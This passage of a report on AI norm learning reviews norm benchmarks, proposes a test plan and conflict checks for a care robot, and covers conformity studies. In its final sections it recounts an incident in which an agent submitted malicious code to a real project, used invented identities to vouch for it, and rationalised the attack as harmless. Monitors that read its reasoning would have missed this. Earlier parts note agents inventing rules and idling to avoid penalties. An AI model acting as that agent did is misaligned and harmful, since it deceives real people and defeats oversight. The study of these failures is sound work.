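Among the four models that Strimling and colleagues tested, the correlations between models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models' answers reduces the typical error by 21%, and adding more models could never reduce it by more than 29%. Averaging the answers of four people whose errors were unrelated would halve it. Asking a few people is therefore a better way to check a model's estimate of a norm than asking another model.

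Some of the models' shared mistakes would matter in a robot. People rated mumbling at the cinema 4.0 on average, but all four models rated it below 2, perhaps because "mumble" usually sounds like a criticism. In a cinema, though, speaking under one's breath is the considerate way to speak. Three of the four models also rated reading in church much too low, probably because people had hymns and prayers in mind and the models treated it like reading a novel.

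A model that estimates norms well for the United States may estimate them poorly elsewhere. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with the survey described earlier, which covered 150 scenarios in 90 societies. Each model estimated the average rating of every scenario in every society. The models underestimated the differences between societies, with estimates that varied only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act. For the typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and surveyed averages across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33.

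Stretching the estimates until they vary as much as the real averages would not help. Let s be the spread of a model's estimates as a share of the true spread, and r the correlation. Leaving aside any error in the overall level, the squared error, compared with simply assuming that all societies are the same, is

1 + s² − 2rs

With GPT-5's average figures (s = 0.49 and r = 0.27), this comes to 0.98, so the model's estimates of the differences reduce the error by only about 2%. Doubling every estimated difference would raise the figure to 1.43, which is 43% more error than assuming that the societies are alike.

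The models did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in these behaviors than in reading a newspaper. Prompts in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The survey samples were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30, so this does not explain the poor results.

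These tests also use written descriptions, whereas a care robot sees a room through cameras. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five older models on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about familiar norms, such as knocking on a door and keeping one's place in a queue. The models answered questions about who had broken the norm and how others had responded, and did better with the stories than with the comics. GPT-4o scored highest on both, but it had also written the stories and drawn the comics, which may have given it an advantage.

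Another test, *Where Norms and References Collide*, is closer to care work. It measures whether models can use norms to work out which object somebody means during tasks such as cleaning and tidying. For example, a carer who tells the robot to clear away the cups presumably does not mean the one Mr Lowe is drinking from.

### Predicting reactions to violations

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang, Bicchieri and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called NormReact to test whether models understand metanorms, the norms for how to respond to violations. It contains 450 scenarios of everyday violations. Each of 871 Americans read three scenarios and said how the violator and various observers would feel, what the observers would do, and what they should do. Participants expected much more restraint from strangers than from family.

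| Observer | Would do nothing | Would confront the violator |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friends | 22% | 35% |
| Coworkers and acquaintances | 38% | 12.5% |
| Strangers | 60% | 8% |

Six models answered the same questions, and all of them predicted more punishment than people did. The three open-weight models greatly overestimated gossip, especially among acquaintances. When asked what observers should do, the models favoured gossip less and open confrontation more, while people still preferred restraint. However, four of the six models shifted towards inaction when the observer was a stranger.

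The models also predicted shame and guilt, which are milder reactions, less often than people did. When people were asked how the violator's close relatives and friends would feel, these two emotions made up about 19% of their answers, compared with between 4% and 11% of the models' answers. A daughter whose father shouts at a carer may well apologise to the carer instead of scolding her father, and a robot that expected only anger would misread the apology.

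Models with similar overall scores can make opposite mistakes. When Claude Opus 4.5 predicted that a stranger would feel anger, contempt or disgust, it was right 80% of the time, and it identified 73% of the cases in which people expected this. Llama 4 Scout was right only 69% of the time but identified 96% of the cases. The usual summary score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of positive predictions that are right and R is the share of real cases that the model finds. This gives 0.76 for Claude and 0.80 for Llama. A robot that relied on Claude would overlook some offence, while one that relied on Llama would expect offence almost everywhere.

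F1 is also a poor way to compare observers. The average score for predicting whether somebody would punish the violator was 0.48 for strangers, while the paper gives the score for close ties as 0.8 in one passage and 0.69 in another. Part of this gap is expected because strangers punish less often. A program that always predicted punishment would score 0.88 if 78% of cases led to punishment and 0.57 if only 40% did, without using any information about the cases.

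Overestimating punishment can lead a robot to dismiss real rules. Suppose it assumes that residents object to 80% of violations, when they actually object to 25%, and it sees five violations that draw no objection. It will reduce the odds that a rule exists by a factor of 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. The correct factor is 0.75⁵, or about 1 in 4. (A later section considers how a model's harsh predictions might affect the people who hear them.)

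The raters were all in the United States, and some scenarios had only three raters. They predicted what other people would do, and nobody checked their predictions. Rai and colleagues note that people, like the models, tend to overestimate punishment. Passengers in the Athens metro did so when they predicted their own behaviour. If the American raters exaggerated in the same way, the models are even further from real behaviour than the comparison suggests.

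### Fifty hidden rules

A model could do well on all of the tests above by recalling what people have written. To test whether models can learn a norm that nobody has written about, Li and colleagues built *NormGym* around 50 arbitrary rules in four families.

- Access rules (12) restrict where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left-hand door.
- Procedure rules (11) restrict how or when they move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
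- Coordination rules (16) set the shape of a queue, which might have to zigzag away from the counter.
- Allocation rules (11) govern who gets what. Agents in orange shirts might have to sit in one corner and those in green in another.

The newcomer enters a simulated café with five to nine other agents and has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. At each step it can move one square or wait. Any agent that breaks the rule immediately gets a red cross visible to everyone. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each violation but gains only 10 for each goal, so breaking the rule never earns it points overall. It has 200 steps to learn, and after each one it writes down its best guess at the rule. At least one of the other agents ignores the rule during this phase, so the newcomer can observe violations.

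The newcomer can then no longer change its guess, and it faces three new episodes in the café and three in a different place, such as a library or a bank. Li and colleagues arranged these episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the rule. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without ever breaking the rule. The table gives the success rates in the café, and its last column gives the overall rate in new places.

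| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All | All, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each rule (25 rules) | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 88% |

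Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule more than doubled its success rate, so most of its failures came from not working out the rule. The remaining 9% or so came from failing to apply a rule it had been given. These failures were avoidable, since an ordinary planning program that knew the rule succeeded every time. Li and colleagues did not test the other models with the rule stated, so we do not know how Claude Opus 5 would have done.

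We can't tell from the 88% human success rate whether Claude Opus 5 is better or worse than a typical person, because Li and colleagues reported only the best attempt at each rule. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 rules, which makes about four attempts per rule, and at least one person succeeded with 22 of the rules. The average success rate across all attempts could be anywhere from 22%, if only one person succeeded with each of those 22 rules, to 88%, if everyone who tried them did. The figure does confirm that people could solve the tasks, which is what the researchers wanted to check.

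The ranking of the best two models is also uncertain, because the 11-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance. With 150 episodes, chance could shift a score near 50% by about 8 percentage points in either direction. But a model uses the same written guess in all three café episodes for a rule, so these episodes tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would in effect be only 50 results, and chance could shift the score by 14 points.

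### How the models learned

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the rules. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after another agent's, and almost never after it had watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not come within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this belief for 56 steps while other agents made 173 such moves without penalty, and dropped it only after being penalized itself. Every violation in *NormGym* draws a penalty, so a single unpenalized move should have been enough to rule the belief out. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

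A care robot that learned like this would have to offend someone to learn each rule. It might also learn rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues split the models' final guesses into separate rules and found that 43% of those from Claude Opus 5 were invented, while another 29% repeated the instructions. For one queueing rule, the model described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several areas that agents had to avoid. An agent can obey such imaginary rules and still pass the test, as long as it reaches its goals, but residents would notice a robot that refused to cross half of their common room.

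GPT-5.6 Sol did this sorting and also graded how closely each model's guesses, including its own, matched the real rule. Thirty people checked 300 of the grades and agreed with 70% of them, but they saw each grade before giving their opinion, which may have swayed them.

To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying the other agents, Li and colleagues took eight rules it had followed perfectly and gave the other agents a harmless habit as well, such as pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time with six of the rules. It did worse with the other two, both about forbidden doors, and in one case it had interpreted the pauses as part of a queueing system. It did better than the newcomers in *Reading the Room*, but these rules were easy for it. A distracting habit would probably lower its performance more on rules it was already unsure about.

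Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. The most effective of several kinds of exercise combined choosing a permitted action with judging whether another agent's move broke the rule. On new rules, the trained model chose a suitable action 57% of the time and judged moves correctly 84% of the time, up from 26% and 53%. Yet its success rate in the full test rose only from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes), and it learned barely more from watching others than before training. Larger models might respond better to the same training.

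*NormGym* is easier than a real common room in some ways, because each community has one rule that never changes, and every violation draws an immediate penalty that everyone can see. But the newcomer can't ask questions, which makes the test harder. A robot that did badly in *NormGym* might manage well enough in a home where staff would explain things.

### A test plan for the care robot

To spare residents the robot's mistakes, the investigator could run the test in the staff room with staff who have agreed to take part. She should invent a large set of rules that the robot cannot already know and draw one at random for each trial. One rule might be that the snack trolley goes round the table anticlockwise, and another that only people with blue lanyards use the green chairs. She should keep the rules off the internet, where a later model might train on them. As in *NormGym*, the quickest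 way to do the task should break the rule, so that the robot cannot comply by accident.

Each trial would use one of four conditions.

| Condition | What happens first | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stated | The robot reads the rule | It cannot follow a rule it knows |
| Rule hidden | It spends an hour among staff who enforce the rule | It cannot work the rule out |
| Rule hidden, with a habit | The same, but everyone also taps the table before sitting down | It confuses habits with rules |
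| No rule | It spends an hour among staff who enforce nothing | It invents rules |

Out of every eight violations, staff should object to about three, look or sigh at four and stay silent at one, to match the responses recorded on the observation sheet. A few extra trials in which staff object every time would show whether the robot has trouble noticing subtle responses. The robot may ask questions, but the investigator should count them, since a robot that asks about everything burdens staff.

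The investigator should record task completion and violations separately, and count a trial as a success only if the robot finishes the task without a violation. Otherwise a robot could score well by doing nothing. Li and colleagues saw this when they trained simple reinforcement-learning agents. Without penalties for violations, the agents finished nearly every task in the café. With penalties, they spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the episodes they did nothing but wait. The investigator should also note whenever the robot avoids something that was permitted.

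Agency workers who have never been to the home could provide the human baseline by attempting the same tasks, with the same instructions and hour of watching. The investigator should report their average and range, not their best results. Each person should be tested on each rule only once, because the investigator can't make them forget a rule they have learned. The robot can be tested on the same rule in every condition if the investigator clears its memory between trials.

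The number of trials depends on what she wants to find out. About 20 different rules in each condition would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as 90% with the rule stated and 50% with it hidden. To distinguish a robot that succeeds 55% of the time from one that succeeds 45% of the time, she would need nearly 400 rules for each. Repeating a trial with the same rule adds less information than trying a new one. If she runs m trials for each rule, and results for the same rule have a correlation of ρ, she needs

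1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many trials as she would with a new rule every time. With three trials per rule and ρ at 0.6, that is 2.2 times as many. She would probably have to run most of the trials in a simulation of the staff room and use the real room to check a sample of them.

Fixed limits need more trials still, because a single failure can be serious. If the robot never reveals a diagnosis in 150 attempts to make it do so, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2%. (The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.)

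Invented rules test whether the robot can learn, but only members of the group can judge how well it follows the home's real norms. Staff and residents could watch short recordings of the robot and say whether most people in the home would find its behaviour acceptable. They should judge it as a robot rather than imagine a carer in its place. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used Krupka and Weber's method with dictator-game choices, and people rated the choices as less appropriate overall when a language model made them on somebody's behalf. They still agreed on which choice was best, so a test that recorded only the best choice would have missed the difference.

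The investigator could also describe the same awkward situation to the robot and some of the staff, ask each to say in their own words what they would do, and compare the answers. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* proposes this kind of comparison as an alternative to multiple-choice questions, which show the robot a list of possible answers that it won't have in the common room.

Members of the home will sometimes disagree with one another. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found enough disagreement among people within one country that they measured how well models matched both the majority choice and the range of answers. The investigator could compare each person's verdict on the recordings with the majority verdict of everyone else, as Rai and colleagues did with their raters. If the average carer agrees with the majority 85% of the time, she shouldn't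 expect the robot to predict those verdicts correctly much more often than that. She should also report the residents' verdicts separately, because the staff may outnumber them and the robot works in the residents' home.

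## Deciding when an agent should depart from a norm, and monitoring its effects

A robot could pass all these tests and still do harm, because some of the norms it follows may be bad. Suppose the carers have an unspoken rule that nobody reports a colleague for handling a resident roughly. They expect one another to keep quiet, and they shun anyone who talks, so this rule fits Bicchieri's definition just as well as the television rule does. A robot that learned only from behaviour and sanctions would learn both rules.

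This is a good objection to an agent that treats every enforced rule as binding. But an agent that overrode local rules whenever it disagreed with them would also override harmless ones, and models are poor at judging how norms differ between places. The robot therefore needs criteria for which reasons justify departing from a norm and how far it may go.

### An order for checking conflicts

The robot could go through five checks, in this order. They are a proposal, and nobody has tested them.

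1. Is there an action that breaks neither rule? Often there is, such as leaving the television alone.
2. Would following the norm endanger anyone? If so, the robot does not follow it. In an emergency, it takes the mildest step that removes the danger and calls a person.
3. Does the law require or forbid the act? If so, the robot obeys the law. A law that only permits something creates no conflict. Ellickson's ranchers had a right to sue but no duty to, so a robot working for one of them could respect the norm against suing.
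4. Does the norm affect the rights or interests of people who had no say in it? If so, somebody should ask them, and the robot takes no part in anything that may be wronging them until then.
5. Do most members privately reject the norm? If so, the robot keeps following it where this is cheap and harms nobody. It does not enforce the norm or tell newcomers that everyone supports it, and it reports the finding to whoever keeps the records.

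Danger comes first because injuries are hard to undo. Private views come last because the evidence about them is weakest, and because a norm that people find tiresome may still be worth keeping. Putting the law above the norm is a problem where the law is unjust. In that case, the robot could decline to act and leave the decision to a person, which is safer than letting it choose which laws to break.

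A robot can depart from a norm by refusing to take part, by reporting the matter, or by intervening, and each step needs stronger evidence than the last. In the case of rough handling, it should refuse to keep the secret and tell the person responsible for protecting residents, but it should not lock the carer out of the building on its own judgement. It should also be open about departing from the norm, so that people can correct it if it is wrong.

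### A norm that most staff privately reject

In the invented survey, only 12 of the 40 carers thought that people should ask before changing the channel. Suppose a second survey with more options shows that 22 of the other 28 want to drop the norm and six don't care. Most of the staff would then clearly reject the norm in private, though they still think their colleagues support it.

Asking is legal and safe, so the first real difficulty comes at the fourth check. The survey left out the residents, whom the rule protects. If most of them want carers to ask, the staff's dislike of asking is a poor reason to stop, since the staff do this work for the residents' benefit. If the residents don't mind either way, the fifth check applies. The robot goes on asking, which takes it a few seconds, while the manager tells the staff that they have misjudged one another and lets them decide.

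Suppose instead that the norm is to stay 20 minutes after each shift without pay, and that the survey gives the same figures. The robot should act differently in this case because the carers who reject the norm are also the people it burdens. Employment law may also forbid the norm. The robot should stop asking carers to stay late, and it should not tell a new carer that everyone is happy to do so.

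### Who should decide

Somebody has to judge who counts as affected and whether a danger is serious. Every candidate has drawbacks.

| Who decides | Reason to choose them | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It is there when the conflict arises | It may reason its way to whatever finishes its task |
| The developer | It can test a rule in many homes | It doesn't know this home, and its opinion would apply in all of them |
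| The manager | She knows the home and answers for it | She may prefer whatever is cheap or avoids trouble |
| The staff | They live with the norm | They can outvote the residents, and may vote as they think colleagues want |
| The residents | The home is theirs | Some cannot express a view, and some may want things that are unfair to staff |
| An outside inspector | She has no stake in the outcome | She visits rarely and decides slowly |

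It makes sense for developers and the law to set the limits on danger and illegality, and for a panel of residents and staff, voting in secret, to decide about local norms, with an appeal to the inspector. The agent itself should decide only whether to pause or refuse, since a person can usually reverse either decision. Even a refusal can do harm, for example if a robot is supposed to help somebody out of a chair, so the panel should list the tasks that the robot must hand to a person if it refuses them.

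### Yielding to a majority

An agent's refusal is worth little if the agent gives in as soon as others disagree. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer because everyone else in the room had given it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often 12 language models conformed to a wrong answer when placed among seven peers, and varied how many of those peers backed it.

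| Allies among the seven peers | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

A single ally is usually enough for a person to resist the majority. The small and medium models kept conforming almost as much until the wrong answer was nearly outnumbered. A robot that runs on a small model might therefore go along with careless staff even if one conscientious carer objected.

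Other tests found no conformity. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models answered a perceptual question correctly even when a unanimous majority gave the wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B never conformed in 120 trials. Telling the models which famous experiment they were in made no difference to two Llama models, but it greatly changed how gpt-oss-120B behaved. When its instructions also gave it an agreeable personality, that model conformed in 97% of trials, and in 86% when the subject matter changed. Some of the conformity in published studies may therefore come from models acting out an experiment they have read about. Models may also conform less when the right answer is obvious, and it is seldom obvious whether a norm is harmful.

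Agreement can also be shallow. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had yielded to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models, researchers could still detect the premise behind the original answer. This resembles pluralistic ignorance in that a group's stated consensus can overstate how much its members agree. But a model can represent an idea without holding it as an opinion, and strengthening the premise restored the original answer only in the Qwen models. As with staff, a manager who polls several robots should collect each robot's answer before it sees the others'.

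### Yielding to rank

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave models roles in 14 unequal pairs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent then tried to persuade the other of something, or made a request that models are supposed to refuse. The requests came from a standard list, which includes some mild ones such as telling a dirty joke.

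| Model | Persuaded by a subordinate | Persuaded by a superior | Complied with a subordinate | Complied with a superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

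Every model complied more with superiors. The gaps are small in percentage points, but they amount to relative increases of 29% to 61%. GPT-5 judged the conversations and agreed with human annotators on compliance in only 80% of the cases they checked, so the rates are rough, though errors that affected both conditions equally would not have created the gap.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) measured how often models moved their ratings towards a partner's. When the two models were equally capable, assigned status produced a gap of 35 percentage points in how often they did this. Differences in ability had a larger effect than status, and giving the more capable model high status mainly made that model less likely to move towards its partner's ratings.

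An agent should sometimes defer to people with more authority, since a manager may decide things that a visitor may not. But whether a request is dangerous does not depend on who makes it. In a care home, the residents may well have the lowest status, and a robot that defers to status could give their objections too little weight. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an investigator could do so by having a resident, a carer and the manager make the same unsafe request in the same words.

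### Conventions among agents

Groups of agents can also develop rules that no person gave them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play a naming game like the one Centola and colleagues gave to people. The groups settled on shared names without a leader. They could also develop a strong preference for one name when individual agents had shown none, so testing a single agent would not have revealed it. A committed minority could then impose a different convention on the rest.

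De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions in the same spirit, with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In a typical simulation, 50 copies of one model each held one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw everyone else's opinion and stated its own. Let m be the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The chance that an agent chose the first was close to

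P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, β is how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own leaning.

Suppose 50 care robots have β = 2 and a slight leaning, h = 0.1, towards asking before they change the channel. A robot that sees an even split between asking and not asking asks 60% of the time. If 45 of the 50 already don't ask, m is −0.8 and a robot asks only 6% of the time, so the group stays stuck in not asking even though every robot leans towards asking. With h = 0.3, a robot in the same situation asks 12% of the time. That is more than the 10% who already ask, so asking slowly recovers. At this value of β, the group can get stuck whenever h is below about 0.27.

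More than 60% of the opinion pairs were in this sticky region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. In one simulation, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones, and the ordinary agents kept the new opinion after the stubborn ones had left. When the topic was renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

The paper attributes such takeovers to "small numbers" of agents, but 35 out of 85 is 41%. It uses "misaligned" to mean only that a group holds the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start, whether or not that is harmful. Following the majority is also useful because it lets large groups of agents coordinate, according to earlier research described in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026).

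Little of this carries over directly to a home with 40 carers and a few robots. In these simulations, every agent was a copy of the same model, saw all the opinions at once and remembered nothing. Carers remember, have friends and enemies, and care about the outcome, so the simulated tipping points are not a sound basis for predicting what they will do. But robots running the same model could still mistake a shared error for independent agreement.

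It is less clear whether people would give in to a group of robots. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) distinguishes conforming because others are probably right from conforming to be accepted. It describes earlier findings as mixed. Many studies suggest that people apply social rules to machines without thinking, but one found that users treated several agents as a search tool and did not find their agreement more convincing.

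### How agents could change human norms

Agents might change what people expect of one another in at least three ways, and researchers have measured at most part of each process.

| Way | Measured | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating disapproval | Models predict more punishment than people do | People who hear these predictions become more cautious or harsher |
| Spreading one group's manners | Models underestimate differences between societies, and most default to something close to American ratings | Local customs fade as people take the same advice |
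| Leaving violations unsanctioned | In theory and simulations, rules can depend on members punishing violations | Human norms weaken where agents ignore violations |

The first conjecture is plausible because information about others changes what people do, as the men in Riyadh showed. Suppose a new carer asks an assistant how residents would react if she changed the channel without asking them, and it wrongly predicts that they would be angry. She then asks the residents first every time, and so does everyone else who consults the assistant. The mistake can last because nobody changes the channel without asking and discovers that the residents don't mind.

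If thousands of care homes used one assistant, the manners it recommends could spread to all of them, even if no carer ever moved between homes. This would be less of a concern if people took advice from many different models. People may also ignore advice that sounds foreign, and carers still learn mostly from one another.

As for the third, a robot that ignores queue-jumping may not affect the norm if residents see it as equipment. Robots' behaviour could matter more if they replaced most of a carer's colleagues, as in the shift-swapping example. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) discusses emergent norms among agents and warns of implicit social scoring in welfare services, but it derives these risks from scenarios, not measurements.

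Researchers could test all three conjectures in a trial. They would introduce the assistant in a randomly chosen half of a set of homes, and survey the staff's expectations in every home before and six months after. They should also count violations and sanctions.

### The case of the false reviewers

In July 2026, an agent broke norms that people rarely need to state. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In all of the runs, the agents had internet access and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

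In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone warned that the code was malware, one of the fake accounts vouched for the code. Willison (2026) quotes a summary of the model's reasoning from AISI's technical report. According to the summary, the model planned to post this endorsement a few minutes after its own denial so that the endorsement would read "as independent feedback". The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

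The agent clearly knew the norm that reviewers should be independent, because its plan depended on the maintainer trusting an independent review. Someone who wants to deceive a group needs the same knowledge of its expectations as an honest member. Training the agent to infer hidden norms better would not have prevented the deception, and might have made it more convincing.

But the agent called the people it was targeting "personas" and said they were part of the exercise, so it may have thought the norm did not apply. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation at AISI. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly,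 that the attack was out of scope and would hurt a real person. Even with 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 out of 25 samples.

So the model mostly obeyed a direct ban, but knowing that it would harm somebody did not stop it. Its reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the attack go on. In a separate incident that Anthropic assessed, fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the same evidence one piece at a time and were much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system.

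The main fault therefore seems to be that the model knew the norm but was not motivated to follow it, and used biased reasoning to justify breaking it. This conclusion is tentative because the replays were simulations, and the model may have recognized this. AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. A faulty prompt also contributed in a number of runs by leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although in others it misbehaved with a legitimate route available.

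The problem affects several models. In AISI's replays, six of the seven models frequently attacked after additions that led them to say, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. How often other models attack evidently depends on what they have been told and where the replay starts.

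This casts doubt on letting the care robot decide whether a norm applies to the task it is doing. The designers could give the five checks to a separate copy of the model that has no task to finish and can block the action. This copy should see the evidence but not the first copy's reasoning. Anthropic found that monitors that read the reasoning would have missed its Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the target was simulated. A second copy would still make many of the same mistakes, so a person should review anything serious.

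### Institutions, repeat interviews and complaints

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes bodies that classify conduct as acceptable or not, like those in Hadfield and Weingast's theory, but that issue rulings agents can read and work as fast as agents do. The theory suggests that people will coordinate on such a body's rulings only if these are stable, clear, general and impartial. In a democracy, its members must also ultimately control the body. In the care home, the body could be the panel of residents and staff, with a dated list of decisions that the robot checks before it acts.

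A panel like this would help with doubtful cases, such as a visitor who wants to watch the tennis. It would have done little in July, because the agent already knew what it was violating. AISI's replays with an explicit ban suggest that a clear ruling can restrain a model when general knowledge of norms does not. But the panel cannot foresee every act that needs a ban, and 3 failures in 25 is far too many where somebody could get hurt.

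Repeat interviews would show when a norm has changed or when people no longer privately support it. But after a year with robots in the home, staff may describe expectations that the robots helped to create. The investigator therefore needs a survey from before the robots arrived and, if possible, a similar home without robots for comparison. She should also interview newcomers and people who have left, since long-serving staff may no longer notice what has changed.

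Complaints reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about. In July, a member of the public examined the suspicious code and warned the maintainer. The agent replied under two names, so an agent's reply to a complaint should never count as independent evidence. The home's robot should stop the disputed behaviour until a person has ruled on the complaint, unless stopping is itself dangerous. Complaints should go to someone other than the manager who ordered the behaviour.

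However, few people complain. If residents spoke up as rarely as passengers who saw someone litter in the Athens metro, one complaint would mean that about 25 people had noticed the problem. Residents with dementia may be unable to complain at all. Somebody who knows them should watch for signs of distress when the robot is near, and have the authority to send it out of the room.

An opinion column in the newspaper Mint supports a different remedy, arguing that agents misbehave because there is nobody whose good opinion they want. It favours permanent identities and portable records of conduct, so that an agent with a bad reputation would lose opportunities. This could discourage an agent that plans ahead, but only if it cannot open a new account, which the agent in July considered doing after people challenged it. A care robot has one body, so it cannot pose as a second reviewer in person,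 but its software can send messages under any name that the home's systems accept. Those systems should therefore accept only one name from it.
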